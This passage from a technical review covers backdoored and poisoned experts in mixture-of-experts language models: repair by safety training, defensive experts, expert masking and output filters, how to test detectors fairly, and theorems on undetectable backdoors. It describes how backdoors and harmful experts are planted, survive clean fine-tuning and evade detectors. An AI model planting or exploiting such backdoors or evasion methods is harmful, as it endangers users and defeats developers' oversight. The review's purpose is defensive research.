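SafeMoE protects an initially safe model from harmful data in later fine-tuning, which is a different threat from a poisoned expert. It does this by preserving the model's safe routing, which a model newly assembled from donors doesn't have. Once router training has made such a model safe, SafeMoE might stop later fine-tuning from undoing the repair, but the published experiments don't test this.

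A jailbreak, which rewords a request so that a model answers what it would otherwise refuse, could also reach the harmful weights. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreaks in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* and found that safety training could lower the harm score by steering requests towards experts that were already safe, even when the training could change every weight. The improvement collapsed when they restored the original routing. Changing the set of experts is another risk, since one of the poisoned models described earlier became far more harmful without its code expert. If the model is public, anyone can also replace its routers, which in the Llama model contain about 344,000 weights and take up less than a megabyte.

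### Safety training for the experts

Kim and colleagues also unfroze the experts in layers 8 to 11, which were critical to MoEvil's attack, and repeated the safety training. This greatly reduced the harm even with two or three poisoned experts, but it multiplied the number of trainable parameters by 3,512.

That figure follows from the size of the model. Each router has four rows of 3,072 weights, so the 28 routers have 344,064 weights. Each expert has three matrices of 3,072 by 8,192, or about 75.5 million weights, and the four layers contain 16 experts. The routers and these experts together have about 1.21 billion weights.

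The main extra requirement is memory. A common training program stores three additional numbers for every trainable weight. At four bytes each, these take up about 4 megabytes for the routers and 14.5 gigabytes for the routers and 16 experts. Training time should rise by much less than 3,512 times, because the program also has to run the frozen experts and pass error signals back through them. A developer might therefore be able to do the repair on one large graphics card, if it can also hold the model and its frozen copy.

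Kim and colleagues chose the four layers by analysing an attack they had designed. A developer facing an unknown attack wouldn't know which layers to choose. Unfreezing the experts in all 28 layers would give about 24,600 times as many trainable parameters as training the routers alone.

Liang and colleagues choose which experts to retrain by pairing a harmful request that the model refuses with a jailbreak version that it answers, and looking for experts that the router selects more often for the jailbreak. They freeze the routers and train only those experts to refuse, so that the training can't succeed by routing the request to other experts. Then they freeze the experts and train the routers to treat the jailbreak like the plain request. On OLMoE, Qwen3 and Mixtral, this gave almost complete protection against the single-message jailbreaks they tried and preserved general ability.

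None of those models contained a deliberately poisoned expert, but the method seems well suited to repairing an expert that complies with harmful requests. The developer could also test the repair by restoring the old routers while keeping the retrained experts. If the model still refuses harmful requests, the training has changed the experts themselves. A backdoor is much harder to repair this way, because the developer has no triggered requests to build the pairs from.

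### Adding a defensive expert

A developer can also turn MoEvil's method against it. Kim and colleagues trained the code expert to prefer safe answers and adapted their attack so that the router would favour this expert when the model began a refusal. They then assembled the model as usual. These are the harmfulness scores for the Llama models:

| Mathematics expert | Ordinary code expert | Defensive code expert |
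|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Preference baseline | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Imitation baseline | 51.92 | 0.58 |
| MoEvil | 79.42 | 29.81 |

The defence hardly affected task performance. The average score across the four tasks fell from 96.41% to 96.24% with MoEvil's expert in the model, and from 95.66% to 95.65% in the honest model. This makes the defence attractive as a precaution, since the developer loses almost no performance if every donor turns out to be honest. Only one expert needs extra training, but the developer has to do this before training the routers.

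However, the model with MoEvil's expert still gave harmful responses to 155 of the 520 requests, far too many for release. The test also favoured the defender, who knew how the attack worked and trained on the same set of harmful requests as the attacker, with the preferred answers reversed. The defence would probably be less effective against an unfamiliar attack. It does look useful against the imitation baseline, where harmful responses fell from 270 to 3.

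### General remedies for backdoors

Wang and colleagues tested their backdoor against seven defences designed for ordinary language models. Two of them, the scanner BAIT and the word filter ONION, failed as described earlier. The other five change the model or how it generates text. The researchers tried these five on five backdoors in Mixtral, each meant to make the model produce an insult. The table shows the results for three of those backdoors. Its last column gives the helpfulness rating, out of ten, of ordinary answers from the model with Wang and colleagues' own backdoor.

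| Defence | Odd pair of words | "Current year" | Wang and colleagues' trigger | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 99.0% | 100% | 5.89 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 90.0% | 86.5% | 98.5% | 5.96 |
| Pruning | 82.0% | 11.0% | 85.5% | 5.50 |
| Storing weights at lower precision | 97.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 5.90 |
| Changing how the model picks words | 94.5% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 5.64 |
| CROW | 34.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% | 5.31 |

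(CROW is a form of fine-tuning that encourages activations to change consistently from layer to layer.)

The backdoor worked on more than 80% of triggered inputs with every defence tested. A longer round of clean fine-tuning, with 4,000 examples and three passes through the data, left the success rate at 92.5%. Without the trigger, the fine-tuned model never produced the insult, so a developer who tested it on ordinary prompts would have thought it was clean.

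Wang and colleagues attribute this to the low use of the altered experts, which gives clean training few chances to update them. That can't be the whole explanation, because clean training does reach the altered experts in Mixtral, where they process about a fifth of ordinary tokens. Wang and colleagues also say that they planted the table's other two backdoors in the same experts and varied only the trigger, yet pruning cut the success rate of the "Current year" backdoor to 11.0%, so the choice of trigger must matter a great deal. A simpler obstacle is that clean examples never contain the trigger. If the model already answers them well, training on them provides little signal to change how it responds to the trigger.

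Clean fine-tuning did work on a small image model. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Patch-based Mixture of Experts*, Chan, te Lintelo and Picek (2025) planted a backdoor triggered by a small black square, then tried fine-pruning. Pruning alone left the attack success rate at 94% to 95% and lowered accuracy, from 84.9% to 80.1% when they pruned 10% of one layer and from 85.2% to 72.2% when they pruned 30%. Five rounds of fine-tuning after pruning lowered the success rate to about 2%, with a final accuracy loss of 1.4%.

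Chan and colleagues suggest that pruning failed because they pruned only one layer and the backdoor may have been elsewhere. Fine-tuning succeeded, but it may not work as well on language models. In their image model, every expert receives 16 of the 64 patches of every picture, so every expert is used during retraining. Training the whole model had taken only 25 rounds, so the five rounds of fine-tuning were substantial. Chan and colleagues also tested the defence on only one dataset with one trigger.

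The result doesn't hold for every kind of model. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) attacks a model that retrieves documents for a search system. The model's score on triggered questions stayed at about 25.5 after clean fine-tuning, with or without pruning, while its score on ordinary questions was about 54 to 56.

Newer methods try to remove an unknown backdoor more selectively:

- *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore it. Backdoors for the same task can change a model's activations in similar ways, so removing the known one may weaken the unknown one too.
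- *Plato's Form* (2026) compares pairs of clean and backdoored models to find a typical pattern of changes, and suppresses only the part of the suspect's weights that matches it. This preserved performance on clean fine-tuned models, which makes the method more suitable when the developer doesn't know whether there is a backdoor.
- *Lethe* (2025) trains a clean model on a small dataset and merges it with the suspect, so that the clean weights dilute the backdoor.

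These methods are for general language models, and it isn't clear how well they would work on a backdoor in two experts of one layer. The first also requires guessing what the hidden behaviour looks like, since the dummy backdoor needs a similar target.

### Removing little-used experts

Wang and colleagues also tried two defences made for mixture-of-experts models. Neither needs the trigger, a clean reference or the identity of the altered experts. The first removes every expert that gets less than an equal share of the router's selections. The second runs 100 ordinary prompts, then masks the least-used experts in each layer (two of eight in Mixtral and eight of 64 in OLMoE) and sends their tokens to other experts.

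| Model | Defence | Attack success | Helpfulness | Summarising | Product classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | None | 100% | 5.89 | 38.22 | 74.83% |
| Mixtral | Removal | 0% | 3.27 | 29.81 | 46.33% |
| Mixtral | Masking | 18.0% | 5.30 | 35.98 | 56.33% |
| OLMoE | None | 100% | 5.43 | 31.56 | 52.00% |
| OLMoE | Removal | 0% | 2.93 | 5.90 | 24.00% |
| OLMoE | Masking | 0.5% | 4.47 | 22.09 | 47.00% |

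Removal stopped the backdoor in both models but made them far worse at unrelated tasks. OLMoE lost more than four fifths of its summarising score. This is unsurprising because the rule removes every expert with below-average use, and experts rarely used for one task may be essential to another. A clean model would probably lose about as much performance, so a developer could hardly justify using this defence as a precaution.

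Masking is gentler, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it suits models with many experts, where each masked expert affects a smaller share of the routing. The attack success rates support this, but the results for lost ability are mixed. Mixtral, which has fewer experts, lost more than OLMoE in product classification, but OLMoE lost 30% of its summarising score and Mixtral lost 6%.

Both defences also assume that the attacker chose little-used experts. Backdoors in heavily used experts also worked well in the earlier comparison, and masking the least-used experts would leave those backdoors in place. Masking the most-used experts would presumably damage the model even more.

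### Filtering what the model writes

A separate moderation model can check each request or answer and block harmful ones without changing the suspect model, which makes it the easiest remedy to add or remove. If a filter caught 90% of harmful answers, whichever model wrote them, MoEvil's model would still give harmful answers to about 7.9% of harmful requests, or 3.0% with the defensive expert. Kim and colleagues recommend combining filters with safety training, because other researchers have found that carefully designed jailbreaks can get past widely used filters.

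A filter has to process every answer, which takes extra compute. The classifier that Kim and colleagues used to measure harm has eight billion parameters, more than any of their donor models. A filter can also block harmless answers, which users may notice more than a small drop in a benchmark score.

Filters work best when the harm is visible in the text. They could catch a backdoor that makes the model insult users, but probably not one that makes it label a bad film review as positive, since the word "positive" is harmless by itself. *CleanGen* (2024) partly solves this by comparing the suspect model with a second model as it writes. When the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than the second model does, the defence replaces it with a token from the second model. This assumes that the same trigger doesn't also control the second model. For an assembled model, the base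 model is a natural choice of second model, but a specialist expert is meant to give higher probabilities than the base model to correct tokens in its own subject, so the defence might replace some of the expert's correct answers.

### Rejecting or retraining a donor

If the developer still has the donor models, it may be easier to deal with suspect donors before assembling them. If one complies with harmful requests when tested alone, the developer knows which donor to reject or give safety training. That donor's feed-forward networks contain less than twice the number of weights trained in the four-layer repair. The developer can test the retrained donor without other experts hiding any remaining harm, and has to do the work only once for each donor file. Kim and colleagues worry about the burden of retraining every donor, which this developer can avoid.

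Safety training gives much less reassurance against a backdoor, because it would have to change the model's response to a trigger that isn't in the training data. If the developer can't trust the supplier, the surest remedy is to leave out the expert and train a replacement from the public base model. How hard this is depends mainly on whether the developer has suitable data, and in designs like FlexOlmo they don't.

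A developer with an altered copy of a public model can go back to the original release. This loses any improvement the altered version offered, but a developer with data for the task may be able to reproduce it by fine-tuning the original. The clean versions that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned for comparison were nearly always about as accurate as the backdoored ones.

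## Judging a detector by its errors and its cost

A developer deciding whether to release, retrain or reject an expert needs to know how far to trust the detector. A false alarm can lead them to reject a good expert, and a miss can put a poisoned one into the finished model. A detector's published error rates depend heavily on how the researchers built their test, and the chance that an alarm is correct also depends on how common poisoned experts are.

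### Building a fair test

In a fair test, the clean and poisoned experts differ only in the poison. For each task, the tester trains one clean and one poisoned expert from the same base model, with the same ordinary examples, number of training steps, learning rate and random seed. The clean expert also needs substitutes for the poisoned examples, or it will train for fewer steps. The best substitutes are the same prompts, including the trigger, paired with normal answers, as in the controls of Petrowitsch and colleagues.

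Without this matching, a classifier can score very well while learning nothing about poison. Suppose a tester trains 100 clean experts on 100,000 examples each, and 100 poisoned experts on the same data plus 5,000 poisoned examples. The poisoned experts train for 5% longer, so their weights move slightly further from the base model. Say the size of the change averages 10.0 in the clean experts and 10.4 in the poisoned ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group. A classifier that flags every expert above 10.2 will be right about 98% of the time. But it has only learned to measure the length of training, so if an honest supplier submits an expert trained on 110,000 examples, with a change of about 10.8, the classifier will flag that too.

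The tester can check for this by splitting the clean experts into groups that differ only in training length, learning rate or batch size. A detector that flags one group much more often than another is responding to the training recipe. This seems to be a common problem. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report on a US intelligence research programme that tested backdoor detectors for several years. The learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data significantly affected how well the detectors worked. In a test round on malware classifiers, five of the better detectors correctly classified 61% of the models trained with a learning rate below 0.001, but only 50% of the others.

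Clean and poisoned experts should also be about equally good at their tasks. The TrojAI organisers had trouble with detectors that flagged badly trained models, because a model that keeps misclassifying one category can look as if it has a backdoor.

Both members of a matched pair belong on the same side of the train-test split, and so do all the layers of one donor. A donor with 28 layers contributes 28 feed-forward networks, but they aren't independent examples. A classifier trained on 20 of them might simply recognise the donor in the other eight.

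The test set should include kinds of attack the detector has never seen, as well as clean experts in unfamiliar subjects. Reese and colleagues ran detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from each round, and one team's detector did well on its own round but poorly on the other two. Transferring a detector to another kind of model can be even harder. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) reports that a pattern in the weights that had revealed backdoors in TrojAI's image models wasn't found in backdoored language models that process code.

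A detector's accuracy also depends on how the models began training. A simple weight classifier in TrojAI had an AUROC of 1.0 on one group of image models that started from published weights. On small digit-recognition models that started from random weights, its AUROC was 0.54, and it rose to 0.87 only after the researchers sorted each model's weights to make them comparable. Most donated experts start from a public base model, so the relevant test for them is one on fine-tuned models. That test would be weak evidence of how well a detector works on experts trained from scratch.

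The tester needs several random seeds per setting because, as Lelle found, the seed can change a weight statistic more than the poison does. The tester should report the average error rates and how much they vary between seeds.

The test is hardest when an attacker has the detector and tries to build experts that pass it. The tester should fix the detection threshold beforehand and report the attack success rate and ordinary accuracy of the experts that pass, since an expert that escapes detection by losing its backdoor is no longer a threat. Detector developers can adapt to a test too. TrojAI kept its test models secret and let each team submit roughly every 12 hours, but a team could still improve its score by trial and error without finding a better method. The organisers used a further set of models to check for this. In the round they examined, they found detectors that had overfitted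 to the public training models but no sign of overfitting to the secret test set.

The test also has to include enough models. *HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector for models that process both images and text, using 24 clean and 24 poisoned models trained with identical settings for each base model and attack. The models are well matched, but even if a detector flagged none of the 24 clean ones, its true false positive rate could be as high as 11.7% (at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate above 1% at the same confidence takes 299 clean models without a false alarm. Reese and colleagues report that even their simpler models took 5 to 10 hours each to train on an A100 data-centre graphics card. At that speed, training 299 matched pairs would take about 3,000 to 6,000 hours on one card.

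### What existing benchmarks cover

TrojAI produced 19,264 models for its tests, about half of them with backdoors. They covered images, text, reinforcement learning and computer security, but few were large language models. NIST, the US standards institute, ran the evaluations. The April 2024 language-model round used fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, according to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*. It had 12 training models and 12 test models, and four teams achieved a perfect AUROC of 1.0. In October 2024, a round on instruction-tuned models had 11 training models and 136 test models, and no submitted detector reached an AUROC of 0.6.

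The perfect scores in the April round may also be partly due to the choice of backdoors. The organisers included a poisoned model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When Reese and colleagues ran the four winning detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, however, weaker backdoors lowered the AUROC by less than 0.05 in the median case. A tester can't predict how much weak backdoors will affect a new detector, so the test set should include some.

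A third language-model round, also from October 2024, dealt with repair. It had two training models and 21 test models, according to NIST's *mitigation llm instruct oct2024*.

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 used a single language model with 1,000 backdoors, ten for each of 100 target sentences, according to its page on the competition website CodaLab. Entrants received all the target sentences and 200 of the triggers, and had to recover the rest. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that finding some text that produced a target sentence was much easier than finding the trigger the organisers had planted. An inspector could still use such a text as a warning. But entrants knew that the model was poisoned and what it would write, so the competition couldn't measure how often a method would flag a clean model.

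No test set of poisoned experts turned up in TrojAI's list of rounds, in the 2023 challenge or in the studies of poisoned experts discussed earlier, though a wider search might find one. The closest substitutes are models that researchers built for their own attacks. Wang and colleagues made clean and backdoored versions of three mixture-of-experts models, but these are altered releases and include no donated experts. A proper test set would contain both altered releases and donated experts, with each donated expert included alone and in several assembled models.

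### How often an alarm is right

A developer has to accept or reject an expert at some threshold, so they need the detection rate (the share of poisoned experts the detector catches) and the false positive rate at that threshold. Many studies summarise a detector by its AUROC, which does not give either rate. In the malware round described above, the five detectors had an average AUROC of 0.72. They classified about 83% of the poisoned models correctly, but only about 28% of the clean ones.

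Even with good error rates, most alarms can be false. Suppose 1% of experts are poisoned, and a weight check catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of clean experts. Out of 10,000 experts, 100 are poisoned and 9,900 are clean. The check flags 90 poisoned experts and 495 clean ones, so it is right in 90 of 585 alarms, or 15.4%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of experts that are poisoned, $t$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, then

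$$P(\text{poisoned}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

An alarm still raises the probability that an expert is poisoned from 1% to 15.4%. A pass lowers it to about 0.1%, because only 10 of the 9,415 experts that pass are poisoned.

The same check would look much better in a benchmark. If half the experts are poisoned, as in TrojAI, 94.7% of the check's alarms are correct, but that falls to 1.8% if one in 1,000 is poisoned. Nobody knows what share of public experts are poisoned, so a developer should repeat this calculation for several plausible shares and see whether the decision changes.

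### Adding a second check

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose the developer runs a trigger search on the 585 flagged experts, with the same error rates as the weight check and errors independent of it. The search flags 81 of the 90 poisoned experts and about 25 of the 495 clean ones, so an expert flagged by both checks has a probability of $81/(81+24.75)$, or 76.6%, of being poisoned. However, requiring both flags raises the number of poisoned experts missed from 10 to 19 out of 100.

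If the developer instead ran both checks on every expert and rejected any that either check flagged, they would catch 99 of the 100 poisoned experts. But they would also reject about 965 clean ones, so only 9.3% of the rejected experts would be poisoned.

The figure of 76.6% holds only if the two checks' errors are independent, and errors on the same expert often aren't. An honest supplier who trains an expert for unusually long may produce both a large weight change and unusually large activations. Checks of weight size and activation size would then flag the same clean expert for the same reason. If the activation check flags 60% of the clean experts that the weight check has already flagged, instead of 5%, there are 297 false alarms and 81 correct ones, and the probability that an expert flagged by both checks is poisoned falls to 21.4%.

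Quite different checks can also raise false alarms for the same reason. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" backdoors, shortcuts that a clean model learns by accident, such as associating cows with grass. A trigger search might find such a shortcut and an activation monitor might confirm it, even though nobody planted it. The developer may still want to fix the shortcut, but agreement between the two checks wouldn't be evidence of poisoning.

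Testers can measure the overlap by running both checks on the same clean experts. If each check has a 5% false positive rate and their errors are independent, both should flag about one clean expert in 400. Twelve joint alarms among 400 would be a clear sign of dependence. With only 20 clean experts, testers would expect almost no joint alarms if the errors were independent, but they would also quite likely see none if the true joint rate were 3%.

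TrojAI's results give some support to combining different methods. Combinations of detectors from several teams did better than combinations from a single team, although some maintained their performance on the further set of secret models better than others.

### Testing a thousand experts at once

With 1,024 clean experts, as in a clean OLMoE, a 1% false positive rate gives about ten false alarms on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

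$$1-0.99^{1024}\approx99.997\%.$$

Rejecting a model if any expert looks suspicious would therefore reject practically every clean model. If two experts were poisoned and the detector had a 90% chance of catching each, the inspector would have about twelve suspects, of which about two would be poisoned. That list would help the inspector choose which experts to test further, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether the model is poisoned.

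The inspector could keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole model below 5% by lowering the false positive rate for each expert to 0.05/1,024, or about one in 20,000. This works even if the errors are related, but measuring such a low rate directly would require tens of thousands of clean experts.

A more practical method is to compare whole models. The inspector fine-tunes 19 clean versions of the original release, records the highest expert score in each, and flags the suspect only if its highest score is above all 19. If the clean versions were made in much the same way as the suspect, the false positive rate is one in 20, regardless of how many experts each model contains. But the method may miss a poisoned expert with only a slightly raised score, because the highest accidental score among a thousand experts may be just as high.

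Trying more statistics also raises the chance of a false alarm. An inspector who tries 20 independent statistics, each with a 5% false positive rate, has a 64% chance of getting at least one alarm from a clean expert. The inspector should choose the statistic before looking at the suspect expert, or tighten the threshold to allow for the number tried.

### What "efficient" means

Four measures show whether an inspection is practical: the number of model runs, the accelerator hours (time used on graphics cards or similar chips), the time a person spends, and how these three grow with the number of experts and layers. Model runs are easy to count, but the count can be misleading because a run on a long prompt takes far more computation than a run on a short one. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few experts per token but has to keep all of them in memory, so testing it may take more hardware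 than the amount of computation suggests.

The accelerator hours should include any reference models the inspector has to train. If preparation takes $F$ hours, each inspection takes $c$ hours and the inspector examines $n$ experts, the average cost per expert is

$$\frac{F}{n}+c.$$

Suppose building the training set for a weight classifier takes 2,000 hours and each inspection takes 36 seconds. The total time would average about 500 hours per donor for a developer with four donors, and about 13 minutes per donor for a repository with 10,000. BAIT needs no reference models, so even at 17 minutes per scan it would take less total time than the classifier for roughly the first 7,300 inspections.

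A slower check isn't necessarily more accurate. One weight-analysis method in TrojAI took about 50 minutes to process a question-answering round and had an AUROC of 0.95. On an object-detection round, it calculated many more features and took 34 hours, but its AUROC was only 0.75.

A person's time can easily become the largest cost. If someone spends two hours on each of the 585 alarms in the earlier example, finding the 90 poisoned experts takes 1,170 hours, or 13 hours each. Weight checks take up a lot of that time because they usually produce only a score, which the inspector then has to interpret. A successful trigger search produces text that anyone can try on the model within minutes. TrojAI ruled out human judgement during its tests, so its results don't show how much a person could improve a detector or how long that would take.

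Reese and colleagues suggest running a fast weight check first, then a trigger search only on the models it flags. With the figures above, and leaving aside the time needed to build the classifier, checking 10,000 experts takes 100 hours and searching the 585 flagged ones takes another 166, compared with about 2,800 hours to search all 10,000. However, the trigger search can't find the ten poisoned experts that the weight check missed, because it isn't run on them.

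| Check | Access required | What it can find | How the cost grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of each donor | Standalone experts | General harmful compliance | With the number of donors and prompts |
| Behaviour of the assembled model | Outputs | Harmful compliance that other experts don't suppress | With the number of prompts and of expert combinations in use |
| Routing | Weights of the assembled model, and preferably a clean reference | Experts with unusual influence, but only weak signs of a backdoor | One pass covers all experts; storage grows with experts × layers |
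| Weights | Expert weights and a clean reference; a classifier also needs many example experts | Altered experts, and suspicious words or directions | With experts × layers, plus the cost of making references |
| Trigger search | Output probabilities or weights, depending on the method | Backdoors with a recoverable trigger or target sentence | With the number of models, candidate triggers and prompts, and often with vocabulary size |
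| Intervention | Weights and an input that activates the fault, and preferably a clean reference | The expert responsible | With experts × layers for single tests, their logarithm for halving, or their square for pairs |

As models grow, the number of tests rises fastest when testing every pair of experts. A model with twice as many experts per layer as OLMoE and twice as many layers would have 4,096 experts. Halving would take 12 rounds instead of ten, testing one expert at a time would take four times as many tests, and testing every pair would take 16 times as many.

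The number of possible expert combinations also grows quickly with the number of donors. Four donors allow 15 assembled models, counting those with only one donor, and ten allow 1,023. A developer who plans to let contributors withdraw should test the combinations they expect to use.

### A sensible order of inspection

The cheapest checks that can settle the matter should come first. For a developer assembling a model from donors, this suggests the following order:

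1. Scan the files for malware, load the weights into a standard implementation, and verify the base model's hash. If a supplier claims not to have changed some part of the model, compare that part with the original.
2. Put harmful requests and task questions to each donor alone. Reject or retrain a donor that complies with harmful requests.
3. Compare each remaining donor's weights with the base model's. Use the results to choose words and experts for closer study.
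4. Search each donor for triggers, starting with any suspicious words from the weights. Test a candidate on new prompts and on a clean reference, and reject the donor if only the donor produces the harmful behaviour.
5. Assemble the model and repeat the behavioural tests. Record the routing as well, so that later changes are easier to investigate.
6. If the assembled model misbehaves and the cause isn't clear, disable or replace experts to find it.

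A user who has only an altered release should compare its hashes with the original's and decide whether the alterations are worth keeping. If they aren't, the user can go back to the original and stop inspecting. Otherwise, the user can inspect the altered experts and routers first, then search the whole model for triggers. A customer of a hosted service can run behavioural tests and, if the service reveals output probabilities, some kinds of trigger search.

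Once inspectors reproduce harmful behaviour that justifies rejecting an expert, they can stop examining it. Finding the exact layer responsible is worthwhile only if the developer wants to repair the expert.

If every check comes back clean, the developer needs another reason to stop. Let $p$ be the remaining probability that the expert is poisoned, $L$ the loss if a poisoned expert gets through, $C$ the cost of the next check, and $R$ the cost of dealing with a false alarm. With $t$ and $f$ as before, another check is worth running only if

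$$p\,t\,L>C+(1-p)\,f\,R.$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.1%, the possible loss is \$1 million, and the check costs \$50, with a 5% chance of a false alarm that would cost \$2,000. If the check catches half of the backdoors the developer is worried about, it prevents an expected loss of \$500 for an expected cost of about \$150, so it is worth running. If it catches only 5% of them, the benefit falls to \$50, which is less than the expected cost, and the developer should not run it.

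The developer has to estimate $p$ and $t$ separately for each kind of poison. A behavioural test that finds nothing hardly changes the probability of a backdoor, and a trigger search that finds nothing lowers that probability only for the kinds of trigger the search could have found.

The developer doesn't have to use the expert after stopping. If $p$ is still 0.1%, the expected loss from using it is \$1,000 when the possible loss is \$1 million, and \$10,000 when the possible loss is \$10 million. If training a trusted replacement costs \$5,000, the developer should keep the expert in the first case and replace it in the second.

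## What theory says about undetectable backdoors

Every detector described so far misses some backdoors. Better detectors might catch them, or some might be undetectable. Theorists have formally asked whether any detector that runs in reasonable time can tell every backdoored network from a clean one. For some kinds of network, no such detector exists if certain problems in cryptography are as hard as they appear.

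"Reasonable time" here means polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, $n$. For an input of size 100, a method that takes $n^3$ steps needs a million, while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs about $1.3\times10^{30}$. A computer doing a billion steps a second would take about 40 trillion years to finish the second.

Cryptography depends on problems that seem to have no polynomial-time solution. A basic assumption is that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but decades of attempts to break the best candidates have failed. The theorems below show that anyone with an efficient detector could use it to solve a problem of this kind.

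A theorem also needs a definition of "clean". Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, compare the networks $h$ that an honest training program produces with the networks $\tilde h$ that an attacker's version produces. A detector $A$ outputs 1 if it flags a network. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every polynomial-time detector,

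$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\big|$$

is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other such fraction as the attacker's secret key gets longer. The first probability is the detection rate and the second is the false positive rate. If they are practically equal, the detector does no better than flagging networks at random.

An expert that complies with harmful requests in general is not undetectable under this definition, because anyone can write a request to which it responds differently from a clean expert.

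### Hiding a backdoor from output tests

The first construction works against an inspector who can only run the model. It uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

The attacker adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier $h$. The new classifier treats its input as a message $w$, a single bit $y$ and a string $\sigma$ that might be a signature:

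$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if }\sigma\text{ is a valid signature of }(w,y)\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The attacker gets the answer they want by setting $y$, signing $(w,y)$ and writing the signature into $\sigma$. In an example from the paper, a bank buys a model that approves loans, and the model's supplier sells applicants small changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

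Finding even one input on which the two classifiers differ would mean forging a signature. Running more tests is therefore hopeless, whereas searching for a two-token trigger takes at most 118 days. Reading the weights doesn't reveal a working trigger either, because the network contains only the public key. Even someone who has seen many triggered inputs can't make a new one.

But the weights may reveal the signature check, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues do not try to hide it there. An inspector with access to the weights could notice the unusual structure and reject the model without triggering the backdoor.

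They also prove that a backdoor can survive later training. The attacker runs three copies of the network and takes a majority vote of their outputs. Changing any one weight affects at most one copy, and the other two outvote it, so gradient descent leaves every weight unchanged. The proof requires yes-or-no outputs, whereas a language model produces probabilities. The developer would also notice that training had no effect on the network. An attacker who supplies a frozen expert doesn't need this protection, because the expert's weights won't be trained further.

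### Hiding a backdoor in the weights

The second construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data, but it covers far fewer networks. The main version is a classifier with one hidden layer:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big),$$

where $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. Honest training draws the vectors $g_i$ from a bell curve and the numbers $b_i$ at random, never changes them, and learns only the weights $w_i$.

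The attacker picks a secret vector $k$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ is almost exactly a whole number plus a half. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts the angle in every cosine by almost exactly half a turn, plus whole turns that make no difference. Suppose $\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i=0.3$ and $\langle g_i,k\rangle=1.5$. The cosine changes from $\cos(2\pi\times0.3)=-0.31$ to $\cos(2\pi\times1.8)=0.31$. Since every term changes sign, so does the sum, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

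The attacker runs the honest program on the honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. Telling the attacker's vectors from honest ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. One weakness is that anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get $k$.

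*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out a more serious weakness. The theorem is still correct, but the key gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without it can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than the attacker's.

Their own construction covers deep networks and does give the attacker an advantage. The first layer must be a random matrix that compresses $n$ numbers to $m$, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$, and it must stay fixed during training. The attacker plants a vector $z$ such that the inputs $x$ and $x+z$ produce almost the same output. Without $z$, nobody can efficiently find two different inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close.

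The backdoor in this case is hard to detect however much computing power the inspector has. For any detector, the detection rate and the false positive rate differ by at most an amount roughly proportional to $\sqrt{m/n}$. If this amount is 1 percentage point, a detector that flags 5% of clean networks catches at most 6% of backdoored ones. An inspector with unlimited time could find $z$ by trying every vector, but honest networks of this kind also contain such vectors, so finding one doesn't prove tampering.

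| | Signature check | Random hidden layer | Random first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved by | Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | Bogdanov and colleagues |
| Inspector sees | Outputs | Outputs, weights and training data | Outputs and weights |
| Networks covered | Any classifier | One hidden layer, with cosines or ReLUs (units that replace negative numbers with zero) | Deep networks whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences much, with whole-number inputs |
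| Attacker controls | The whole network | The random numbers in the hidden layer | The random numbers in the first layer |
| Assumptions | One-way functions exist | Lattice problems are hard (cosines), or finding a faint sparse pattern in noise is hard (ReLUs); few inputs are too close to call | None for the hiding; lattice problems are hard, for the attacker's advantage |
| Effect of the backdoor | The attacker chooses the output | The answer flips | Two different inputs look alike |

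*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the honest weights in the second construction come from a known random distribution, so it is clear what a clean network looks like, which is not the case for real models. Kalavasis and colleagues hid backdoors in the weights of more general networks, including language models, using obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it still works but its code reveals as little as possible. Obfuscation of this strength is still impractical, and Bogdanov and colleagues object that even the honest networks in that work have to contain obfuscated programs. An inspector who found such a program in a donated expert would have good reason to reject the expert even without evidence of a backdoor.

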